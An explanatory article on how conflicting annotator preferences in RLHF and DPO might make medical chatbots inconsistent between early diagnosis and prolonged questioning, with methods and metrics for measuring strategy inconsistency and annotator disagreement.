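# Conflicting annotator preferences and inconsistent conversation in preference-tuned language models

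## The medical chatbot case and how preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People compare possible replies and say which is better, and developers then adjust the model to favour the kind of reply people chose. These annotators (also called labellers or raters) often disagree, and developers usually train one model on all their judgements together. Some researchers suspect that a model that learns from people with conflicting ideas of how a conversation should go might start to switch between those ideas.

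Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, observed that open-source medical chatbots sometimes gave a diagnosis before learning enough about the patient, and at other times kept collecting information without ever reaching one. They suspected that differences among the annotators were the cause. Some physicians, they wrote, take a full history before diagnosing, while others offer a conjectural diagnosis early and then look for evidence to confirm it. A model that learns from both groups would end up with no settled strategy for conducting the whole conversation.

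They wrote that the trouble "appears to originate" in discordant preference data, but they did not test this by varying the disagreement and measuring its effect on the conversations. They went straight to a remedy, a flowchart of rules that replaces the conflicting judgements.

There is also little evidence that a model swings between hasty diagnosis and endless questions. Dou and colleagues put each model through consultations with a simulated patient, stopped every conversation after five rounds, and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next word. Five rounds are too few to reveal endless questioning. They chose that limit because medical models usually needed only two or three rounds to reach a diagnosis, which fits the complaint about haste much better than the complaint about endless questions. Zero temperature removes nearly all chance variation,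 so a model that mixed its strategies at random would have looked consistent. The tests do show that models differ from one another. HuatuoGPT-II, a Chinese medical model, uncovered 5.7% of the key symptoms on average. DISC-MedLLM, another Chinese medical model, uncovered 24.8% but then hedged, telling a patient with appendicitis only that she might have a gastrointestinal problem.

Both faults persist. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, gave eleven models 1,035 cases piece by piece and told them to wait for enough evidence before answering. Over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. Yet MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never gave a final answer in 61.3% of the cases from one small source (62 cases) and 15.2% of those from another. The models received information without having to ask for it, so the test measured when they commit to an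 answer but not how they question a patient.

Physicians also probably do not divide into two camps. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, studies since the 1970s have found that physicians generally form one or a few hypotheses early in a consultation and then gather information to confirm or refute them, and that students do the same. The physicians in *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* always began with a standard set of exploratory questions not tied to any particular hypothesis. Together, these findings suggest that the two styles are often phases of one consultation, in which the physician asks some routine questions, makes an early guess, and then asks questions to test it. Physicians could still differ over when to move from one phase to the next, which would be enough to make their labels conflict.

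### From one comparison to a tuned model

One of the simulated patients is a 22-year-old woman with three days of abdominal pain that has moved. Suppose a model drafts two replies to her first message. Reply A asks where the pain began and whether she has vomited or had a fever. Reply B says that she may have appendicitis and recommends a blood test and an ultrasound. A physician reads both and picks A. Her message, the two replies and the physician's choice make up one preference pair.

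Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a reply, on a scale of five or eight points, but that developers still reduce the mark to a binary choice before training. The label then shows only that one reply was preferred to the other, and both may be poor. In a long conversation, annotators normally judge only the last reply. The physician in the example therefore preferred a question to a guess at one moment, without choosing a strategy for the whole conversation. Any strategy has to emerge from thousands of such choices.

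*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example in which two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers Jacob Zuma, the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator prefers Ramaphosa. An annotator who preferred Zuma would have been wrong, but two competent physicians can choose differently between A and B without either making a mistake.

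The standard way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin by fitting a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of reply y to message x. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

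$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which for each pair means reducing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The formula has one score per reply and no term for who was judging, so the choices of physicians with opposite habits all affect the same score.

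Developers then train the language model to write replies that score well. They also hold it near the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the restraint: the reward model is accurate only on replies like those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The quantity to maximise is

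$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model under training gives reply y, and π_ref is the same probability for the reference model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities have moved. Beta sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, and for two replies it comes to

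$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model was equally likely to ask and to diagnose, and A scores one point more than B. With beta at 1, the ideal tuned model asks about 2.7 times as often as it diagnoses, and with beta at 0.1, about 22,000 times as often. A small beta gives the reward more weight, so even a modest lead in score makes the model ask almost every time. Real training only approximates this solution.

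Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut to the same goal. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that the reward appears as beta times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given message. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss for one pair becomes

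$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chosen} \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rejected} \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still assumes a single underlying score, so it does not resolve conflicting labels.

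### What the medical models had learned from

Of the chatbots in the 2024 tests, the two specialised medical models seem never to have received conflicting preference pairs from physicians.

Dou and colleagues say that DISC-MedLLM used 2,000 items for RLHF, but *DISC-MedLLM* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes training the model to imitate 2,000 "preference" conversations, with no rejected replies and therefore no preference pairs. To produce these conversations, the developers had GPT-4 rewrite a few real consultations, revised the results by hand, and gave them to GPT-3.5 as examples to follow. In *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) likewise trained their model to imitate answers to instructions, including GPT-4's answers to 142,000 real medical questions. The developers of the original HuatuoGPT did use reinforcement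 learning, but in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (2023), a language model such as ChatGPT scores the replies.

Other open medical models did learn from human rankings. *ClinicalGPT* (2023) describes a reward model fitted to such rankings. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, rank replies from their model, Zhongjing, one turn at a time. When two annotators disagreed about an order, another medical expert decided. This removes open conflicts from the data before training, but the expert may not have decided every case by the same standard.

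The proposed cause could have operated in some medical chatbots, but it is a poor explanation for HuatuoGPT-II and DISC-MedLLM. If those two models were inconsistent, imitation is a more likely cause. Bao and colleagues drew 420,000 of DISC-MedLLM's training samples from online consultations with many different doctors, and used GPT-3.5 to make the wording more uniform. This may not have removed differences in when each doctor chose to diagnose.

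### Three things that go by the name of disagreement

When two labels on the same pair conflict, the conflict may have quite different origins.

The simplest is random error. The physician preferred A but misread a line or clicked the wrong button, and recorded B. These errors are not biased in any direction, so they tend to cancel out with enough labels.

Stable differences between people do not cancel out. One physician would pick the question both today and next month, while a colleague would just as reliably pick the early diagnosis. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences from the difficulty of the item and from variation within one person. Whether they count as error depends on the task. In the paper's example, two annotators consistently give opposite verdicts on whether vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures, and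 one of them is wrong. Where no single right answer exists, the same pattern reflects two real preferences. The pattern can also arise because people read the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and each will look perfectly reliable when asked again.

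A single person's choices can also be inconsistent over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same reply 68.0% of the time. Some of that instability must be error, but Chew and colleagues put slips and changes of mind into one within-person term because one repeat is not enough to distinguish them. People also answer without having any preference, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention, such as the wording or order of the replies. Labels of that kind can lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on harmful prompts, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, which random slips alone would be unlikely to cause.

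The story of two schools of physicians requires stable differences between physicians, which the best available figures on medical judgements neither confirm nor exclude. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed some 61,000 physician judgements of chatbot replies against written criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate was highest, at 30.0%, for cases about seeking context, which is close to the question of whether to ask first. Differences between individual physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in labels, but that figure captures general strictness or leniency. A physician who is lenient towards questions and strict towards early guesses could come out as average, and the preference would then be counted in the large unexplained remainder along with ordinary noise.

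### What a model might do with split labels

Suppose the differences are stable, and 60% of physicians prefer the question while 40% prefer the early diagnosis. A model trained on their labels could behave in at least four ways.

- It could follow the majority steadily and question every such patient first. The minority's view leaves no visible trace.
- It could mix the strategies at random. The same message, sent ten times, brings questions on six occasions and a diagnosis on four. Rafailov and colleagues give the general objection to this: if half of all people hold a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half of its answers.
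- It could switch on an irrelevant cue. If the physicians who like early diagnoses happened to label mostly short messages, the model might learn to diagnose whenever a message is short. Sending one message repeatedly would never expose this, while rewording it would.
- It could adopt a compromise that nobody asked for, such as a reply that lists several diseases, commits to none and advises a hospital visit. One general chatbot in the 2024 tests gave the patient with abdominal pain three possible diagnoses and no way to decide between them. The resemblance is no evidence that split labels were the cause.

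A model shows strategy inconsistency when it follows different strategies in the same situation without a relevant reason, either by mixing them at random or by switching between them in response to irrelevant cues. A model that always sides with the majority, or always hedges, may give bad medical advice, but it does so consistently, and that problem needs a different remedy.

The words about reasons matter because a good physician also varies, rightly naming a possible heart attack at once but asking ten questions about vague tiredness. Some cues are harder to classify. Fang and colleagues found that early laboratory results triggered premature answers even from models told to wait, and that holding these results back until later turns avoided accuracy losses of up to 23.3%. A laboratory result is evidence that may justify an answer, but its position in the sequence does not justify one.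 Anyone counting a model's switches has to decide beforehand which cues qualify as reasons.

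## Measuring whether a model's conversational strategy is inconsistent

To find out whether a model is inconsistent, a tester has to put it in the same situation many times and count how often its strategy changes. Most evaluations run each case once and report an average score, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same clinical questions. The average score varied by at most one point, but two runs typically gave different scores on 8% to 20% of the questions, depending on the set-up.

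### Cases and simulated patients

The tester starts with a fixed set of cases, each with a written record of what the patient knows. Each case should be diagnosable through questions alone, because if the patient needs a scan, a model may have good reason to keep asking questions. *MedDialBench* (2026) ran five models once on each of 107 cases and kept the 85 that at least one model diagnosed correctly.

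Before any model sees the cases, physicians should mark which ones call for an immediate answer, which call for questions, and which they could reasonably handle either way. Cases that allow either approach are the most informative, because physicians' labels are most likely to conflict there. But low agreement between a model's runs on an ambiguous case doesn't prove that the labels conflicted, because models also vary on ambiguous tasks for other reasons. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. The models averaged 0.89 on clear requests and 0.79 on vague ones, on a scale where 1 means that every run used the same tools in the same order.

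A second language model then plays the patient and answers from the record. The simulated patient also needs testing. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations, asked each candidate model about symptoms that were and were not on the record. The chosen model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right about every recorded symptom but only 83% of the absent ones. Simulated patients also vary between runs. In *MedKGEval* (2025), three candidates' answers to the same questions had average similarities of 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 would mean no measurable difference.

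If the patient answers differently, the doctor model may be right to act differently. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that such small differences can change what an agent does even when it always picks its most probable words. The safest test is to resample only the model's first reply to an identical message, so that the simulated patient's answers can't affect the result. Full conversations are still necessary to see when the model commits to a strategy, but the first replies should show much of the variation, because Yagubyan found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps.

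### Sampling, rewording and coding

Each case needs many samples. Suppose a model normally asks questions first but diagnoses at once in 10% of conversations. Five samples would include no immediate diagnosis 59% of the time, and twelve samples would include none 28% of the time. The tester should use the temperature and instructions that real users get.

The next step is to reword the opening message without changing the facts, for example by making it shorter, more formal or more colloquial. Kesmen and colleagues found a possible example of an irrelevant cue in their own set-up. In early runs, the standing instructions included a running count of the questions asked so far, and four open models stopped after a median of 8 to 14 questions. When the count instead followed each of the patient's answers, the same models stopped at 17 to 20. The later runs covered more cases and worded the count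 slightly differently, so its position may not explain the whole change. GPT-5.6 stopped at a median of seven questions either way.

The order of the facts can also affect a model's answer. In another experiment, Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 interview each of 195 simulated patients twice. Each patient had two equally severe conditions and the same full record in both interviews, but the opening message gave symptoms of one condition the first time and of the other the second time. GPT-5.6 named the condition from the opening message in 65% of interviews and the other condition in 32%.

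The tester then codes each conversation by what the model did rather than by its wording, because Yagubyan found that fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly even when the model had used the same tools in the same order. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses a simple scheme that marks whether a reply refuses, asks a clarifying question or gives an answer, and a reply can do more than one. For the woman with abdominal pain in the earlier example, the codes could be "asks only", "diagnoses only", "does both" and "does neither". It is best to settle borderline cases in advance, because the coding rules can change the result. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the orders that medical agents placed in repeated runs. One run requested an "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and another an "Orthopedic surgery referral", with the same procedure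 code. Counting such differences in wording as clinical differences would have raised one model's rate of clinical divergence from 0 to 10 of 21 tasks.

Finally, the tester records the turn at which the model commits to a diagnosis. This is easy if the model marks that turn with a fixed phrase, such as the "Diagnosis Ready" that Kesmen and colleagues told models to write before their answer. Two conversations about the same case can both begin with questions, but one may end after two questions and the other after fifteen. Comparing only the first replies would miss this inconsistency, so the tester measures how much the commitment turn varies across conversations about the same case.

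### Within-case agreement

Within-case agreement is the chance that two samples of the same case, picked at random, follow the same strategy. If n is the number of samples and n_s is the number that follow strategy s, then

$$A = \frac{\sum_s n_s(n_s-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a tester sends the woman's message twelve times, and the model diagnoses at once in 4 conversations and asks first in 8. There are 12 × 11 ordered ways to pick two conversations. Both diagnose at once in 4 × 3 of them, and both ask first in 8 × 7, so

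$$A = \frac{4 \times 3 + 8 \times 7}{12 \times 11} = \frac{68}{132} \approx 0.52$$

A model that always used the same strategy would score 1. One that chose at random between two strategies would score 0.5 on average, so 0.52 is close to the worst possible result. With four equally likely strategies, the average would be 0.25, so scores are comparable only when testers use the same strategy codes.

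Bellibatlu and colleagues report the complement of this measure, pairwise disagreement, and a count of the tasks on which at least one run differed. The count grows with the number of runs. A model that departs from its usual strategy in 10% of runs would show a difference on 41% of tasks after five runs and 65% after ten, while its expected pairwise disagreement would be 0.18 for either number of runs.

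Computing agreement within each case avoids counting justified differences between cases as inconsistency. Suppose half of the cases are emergencies. One model diagnoses at once in every emergency and asks first in every other case, while another chooses between the two at random with equal probability. Both diagnose at once in half of their conversations on average, but the first has a within-case agreement of 1 and the second about 0.5. The tester averages agreement over all cases, and should also report it separately for emergencies and ambiguous cases.

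The overall rate of hasty answers doesn't show whether a model's strategy is inconsistent. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, count an answer as premature when it would have been safer to ask for more information, decline or refer the patient elsewhere. Five leading models gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 health questions. A model with that rate could be consistent, failing on the same 30% of questions every time (an agreement of 1), or inconsistent, failing on every question 30% of the time (an agreement of 0.58).

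To catch switching on irrelevant cues, the tester needs a second figure, the chance that a sample from one wording and a sample from another follow the same strategy. These are the long-run values for three imaginary models, given a short and a long version of the same message:

| Behaviour | Agreement within a wording | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks first | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnoses at once in a random third of conversations | 0.56 | 0.56 |
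| Asks after the long message, diagnoses after the short one | 1 | 0 |

High agreement does not guarantee quality, and neither does asking many questions. In the non-emergency cases of *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), models that asked more questions tended to score better on history-taking, but some asked several and still scored poorly.

### Why temperature 0 hides random mixing

Suppose one word decides whether a reply asks a question or gives a diagnosis, and the model gives the asking word a probability of 60% and the diagnosing word 40%. At temperature 1 the model samples with those probabilities, so its within-case agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At 0.7 the model asks about 64% of the time, and at 0.05 it asks over 3,000 times as often as it diagnoses. At 0 it always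 asks, so a tester could not distinguish it from a model that gave the asking word a probability of 99%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on two small open models that had to place orders in a simulated health-record system. They ran each of 50 tasks five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7. Pairwise disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.29 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.33 to 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B at the higher temperature. Llama also placed orders on 43 tasks at the higher temperature and only 21 at the lower one, which complicates the comparison. But of the 20 tasks on which it placed orders at both temperatures, ten became inconsistent at the higher one and none became consistent. Larger models may well be more consistent.

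At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's orders varied on all 43 tasks. It failed 22 of those tasks on every run, so the benchmark's pass rate would not have shown the variation on them.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies in practice. On a private machine handling one request at a time, Bellibatlu and colleagues got the same text in all twenty repetitions of each of twelve tests. When the machine also handled other requests, four of the twelve tests produced more than one text, because processing requests in batches slightly changes the arithmetic. This variation is too small and haphazard to replace proper sampling. Temperature 0 is still useful for comparing wordings, since it removes most of the random variation and leaves the effect of the cue.

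### Two diagnosis benchmarks from 2026

Fang and colleagues revealed cases to models piece by piece and tested premature answering by varying when they asked for the diagnosis. In one condition, the model saw the question and answer options first, and in the other, the question came last. Accuracy was on average about 20 percentage points higher when the question came last than for the first answers in the question-first condition. This suggests that most models could use the evidence when they answered after seeing the whole case.

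The share of answers that came within two turns, over 55%, accompanies a plot for GPT-5-mini alone, and models differed widely. These are some of the results for cases with nine turns:

| Model | Average turn of first answer | Accuracy of first answer | Accuracy with the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 7.2 ± 2.1 | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 ± 2.2 | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 ± 1.4 | 80.4% | 96.1% |
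| Med42-70B | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 40.7% | 90.7% |

Med42-70B, a medical model, almost always answered before it had seen any facts about the patient. It was the worst of the four models and also the most consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's spread of 2.2 turns is across different cases, and much of it could be justified, because some cases become clear sooner than others.

Fang and colleagues came closer to testing for inconsistency by moving laboratory results to different turns within the same ten-turn cases. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer as soon as it saw the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came at turn 5, and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. Part of that fall is expected, because the model had often answered before turn 10. But when results came early, the model also answered quickly in 45.5% of cases from fields such as dermatology and neurology, where diagnosis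 depends less on laboratory work, and those answers were wrong more often.

CLIMB tests a model's questioning by having it play a doctor who interviews a simulated patient with one to four conditions. The model may ask up to twenty questions before naming all the conditions. None of six models found the exact set in more than 10% of interviews. To test whether the models failed because they stopped too soon, Kesmen and colleagues recorded GPT-5.6's diagnosis when it gave one, deleted it from the conversation and told the model to keep asking. After every turn, they also gave the transcript so far to a fresh copy of the model and asked which diagnoses the evidence supported. They kept the copy's answers out of the interview so they could not influence later questions.

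The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. After twenty questions, the probes contained an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. The overlap between listed and true conditions was no greater than when GPT-5.6 stopped on its own.

The models in Fang and colleagues' test received the remaining evidence whatever they did, while those in CLIMB had to ask for it. This result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the finding that waiting helps. GPT-5.6 asked less useful questions than a simple decision tree. In a trial with a fixed menu of 49 questions, each of its questions yielded about 0.27 bits of information about patients with one condition, compared with 0.42 for the tree. A model that asks for longer may be following a better strategy, or it may only be using up the questions it is allowed.

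The menu trial also shows how much the format of a test affects when a model commits. GPT-5.6 used all twenty questions in 334 of 336 menu consultations, but usually stopped after about seven in free conversation. The patients were different, so the comparison does not directly measure inconsistency, but it is a good reason to test a model in the format its users will see.

The two benchmarks show that models often commit at the wrong time and that the order of information affects when they commit. Neither reports repeated runs of the same case under identical conditions, so they don't show how often any of these models mixes strategies at random.

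### How automatic judges mislead

Coding thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so testers often use another language model as a judge. This is risky when the judge has to say which reply is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators had split over 39% and 24% of the pairs respectively. A judge that recognised these splits would call more ties on those pairs. In MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that split annotators and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. In HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often when annotators were split (57.3% against 64.6%), but the rate was 65.0% for pairs on which they held strong opposing preferences.

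The judge's choices can also favour one strategy. Zhang and colleagues scored replies to vague requests out of ten. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, while those that covered several possible readings averaged 8.48. The replies may also have differed in other ways, such as length, so bias against questions may not explain the whole gap. In a small check on WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, the clarifying reply lost in five of six cases.

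A developer who relied on such scores could wrongly treat a steady habit of asking first as a fault. The developer could also miss real inconsistency, because a model that alternated evenly between the two kinds of reply would average 7.71, and so would a model that always gave the same middling reply.

Newer judges may do better. In *CLAIM* (2026), which tests a method for getting models to ask clarifying questions, GPT-5 and human raters broadly agreed on which systems did best on 100 examples. But some of the competing replies were also clarifying questions, so this agreement is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 compares a question with a direct answer.

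It is safer to have the judge record what happened, such as whether a reply asked a question or named a disease, and to check each code against human coding. Reliability can vary a good deal between measures. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with annotations on 208 medical conversations and found correlations from 0.66 for clarity to 0.99 for empathy. Even a good judge's errors lower the measured agreement. If a judge randomly puts 5% of conversations in the wrong one of two categories, a perfectly consistent model will score about 0.905 instead of 1.

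## Measuring how much annotators disagree, and why

If a model's strategy turns out to be inconsistent, the labels it learned from may be the cause. Published datasets are often not enough to check this, because they give one combined label per pair, and some leave out pairs that annotators disagreed on. The original public release of HelpSteer2 omitted samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues needed its creators' help to study the individual labels. A developer will often have to collect new labels on a sample of pairs.

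### Collecting the labels

To test whether physicians fall into two schools, each pair in the sample should compare a response that asks a question with one that gives an early diagnosis. Several physicians should judge every pair, because a few can agree even when the profession is divided. If 60% of physicians prefer the question, two picked at random will agree 52% of the time, three will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree only 9% of the time.

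Each label should identify the person who gave it, and the same people should judge the same pairs so their choices can be compared. Annotators should also be able to mark ties and the strength of their preferences. When annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons, they kept 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). The gap could be due to chance with so few comparisons, but weaker preferences are probably less stable.

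Finally, each annotator should see some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session, so that each annotator has 15 to 20 repeats. They estimate that 500 repeats at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The two replies should swap places the second time, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the first reply would look perfectly reliable. Twenty repeats are enough to detect pure guessing. Someone who chooses at random has about a 2% chance of matching 15 or more of their earlier choices, while someone who normally repeats 90% of their choices has about a 1% chance of matching fewer than 15.

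### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Suppose two physicians judge 100 pairs:

| | Second physician prefers early diagnosis | Second physician prefers the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician prefers early diagnosis | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| First physician prefers the question | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

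They agree on 25 + 25 = 50 pairs, so their raw agreement is 0.50. Some of that would happen by luck. If each had kept the same overall leaning but chosen without regard to the pair, both would have picked the early diagnosis 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time and the question 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time, for an expected agreement of 0.48. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement p_o exceeds the expected agreement p_e, as a share of the most by which it could:

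$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.50 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.04$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck would produce.

The physicians' disagreements follow a pattern, despite a kappa of only 0.04. They disagreed on 50 pairs, and on 35 of those the first physician preferred the early diagnosis. If both were equally inclined to prefer it, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Kappa doesn't reveal this difference because it takes each annotator's overall preference as given when calculating the agreement expected by chance. If one physician always picked the early diagnosis and the other always picked the question, their observed and expected agreement would both be zero. Kappa would then be 0, the same as the average for two people flipping coins. Developers should therefore report both kappa and how often each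 annotator chose the question.

Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but because most criteria fell into one type, they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, and kappa was only about 0.43.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the same idea to more than two annotators. When annotators rate the strength of their preference, quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-point scale, ratings four points apart count sixteen times as much as ratings one point apart.

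### Telling camps from noise

Suppose ten physicians judge every pair of responses, and five always choose the question while the other five always choose the early diagnosis. Of the 45 possible pairings of physicians, the 20 within the same camp always agree and the 25 across camps never do, so the average agreement is 20/45, or 44%. If all ten physicians flipped coins instead, the average agreement would be about 50%.

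Without annotator identities, these two datasets look much alike, though the one with camps appears to have slightly more disagreement. Identities make them easy to tell apart, because any two annotators in the first dataset agree either 100% or 0% of the time, while in the second, after 100 response pairs, nearly all agree with each other between 40% and 60% of the time.

Real data will be less tidy, but the repeated pairs help interpret it. If all the physicians had the same preferences and merely wavered, they would agree with one another about as often as each agreed with their own earlier choices. Physicians who agree with each other 55% of the time but repeat 90% of their own choices have stable differences. If they repeat only 56% of their own choices, there is little evidence of stable differences.

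*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures both how consistent annotators are and how much they agree with each other, though they rated how similar two replies were rather than which was better. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the replies in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Random ratings would be that close only about half the time. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was much weaker, with an alpha of 0.373, so people can evidently judge consistently and still disagree with each other.

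### What divides annotators of general chatbots

The most detailed study of causes is by Zhang and colleagues, who also trained reward models to detect divisive pairs. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators said which reply in each pair was better and whether it was significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

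They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different replies, unless all the marks were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The quadratic weighted kappas were 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so agreement was well above chance but far from perfect.

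To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each. One pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
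| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply discusses the considerations in 356 words, the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person, and neither is wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, technical level and underspecified requests influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes.

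That is plausible, but the coding is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem. The coders inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and agreed with one another only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They coded only pairs on which annotators had disagreed. Most pairs of replies differ in length, so a coder could often name length as the cause whether or not it had influenced anyone. The coders also couldn't tell from the replies whether an annotator would make the same choice again.

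The underspecified requests are the closest match to the medical case. A patient who reports only three days of abdominal pain has left out most of what a doctor needs, and annotators can reasonably disagree about whether the model should ask for more details or start answering.

### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many labels reflect preferences. They searched two datasets for people who had scored similar items differently. One was PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants rated chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. Ghafouri and colleagues paired each person's scores on similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.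 The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs.

This number is probably far too high, because the researchers measured the similarity of the prompts, not the replies. In PRISM, up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer. Participants were meant to give different scores to different answers, and such cases may well make up most of the count. In one of the paper's robustness checks, 55% of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent, and PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts alone could supply up to 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. In a much smaller pool of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent, and the two replies were identical in only 65 of those.

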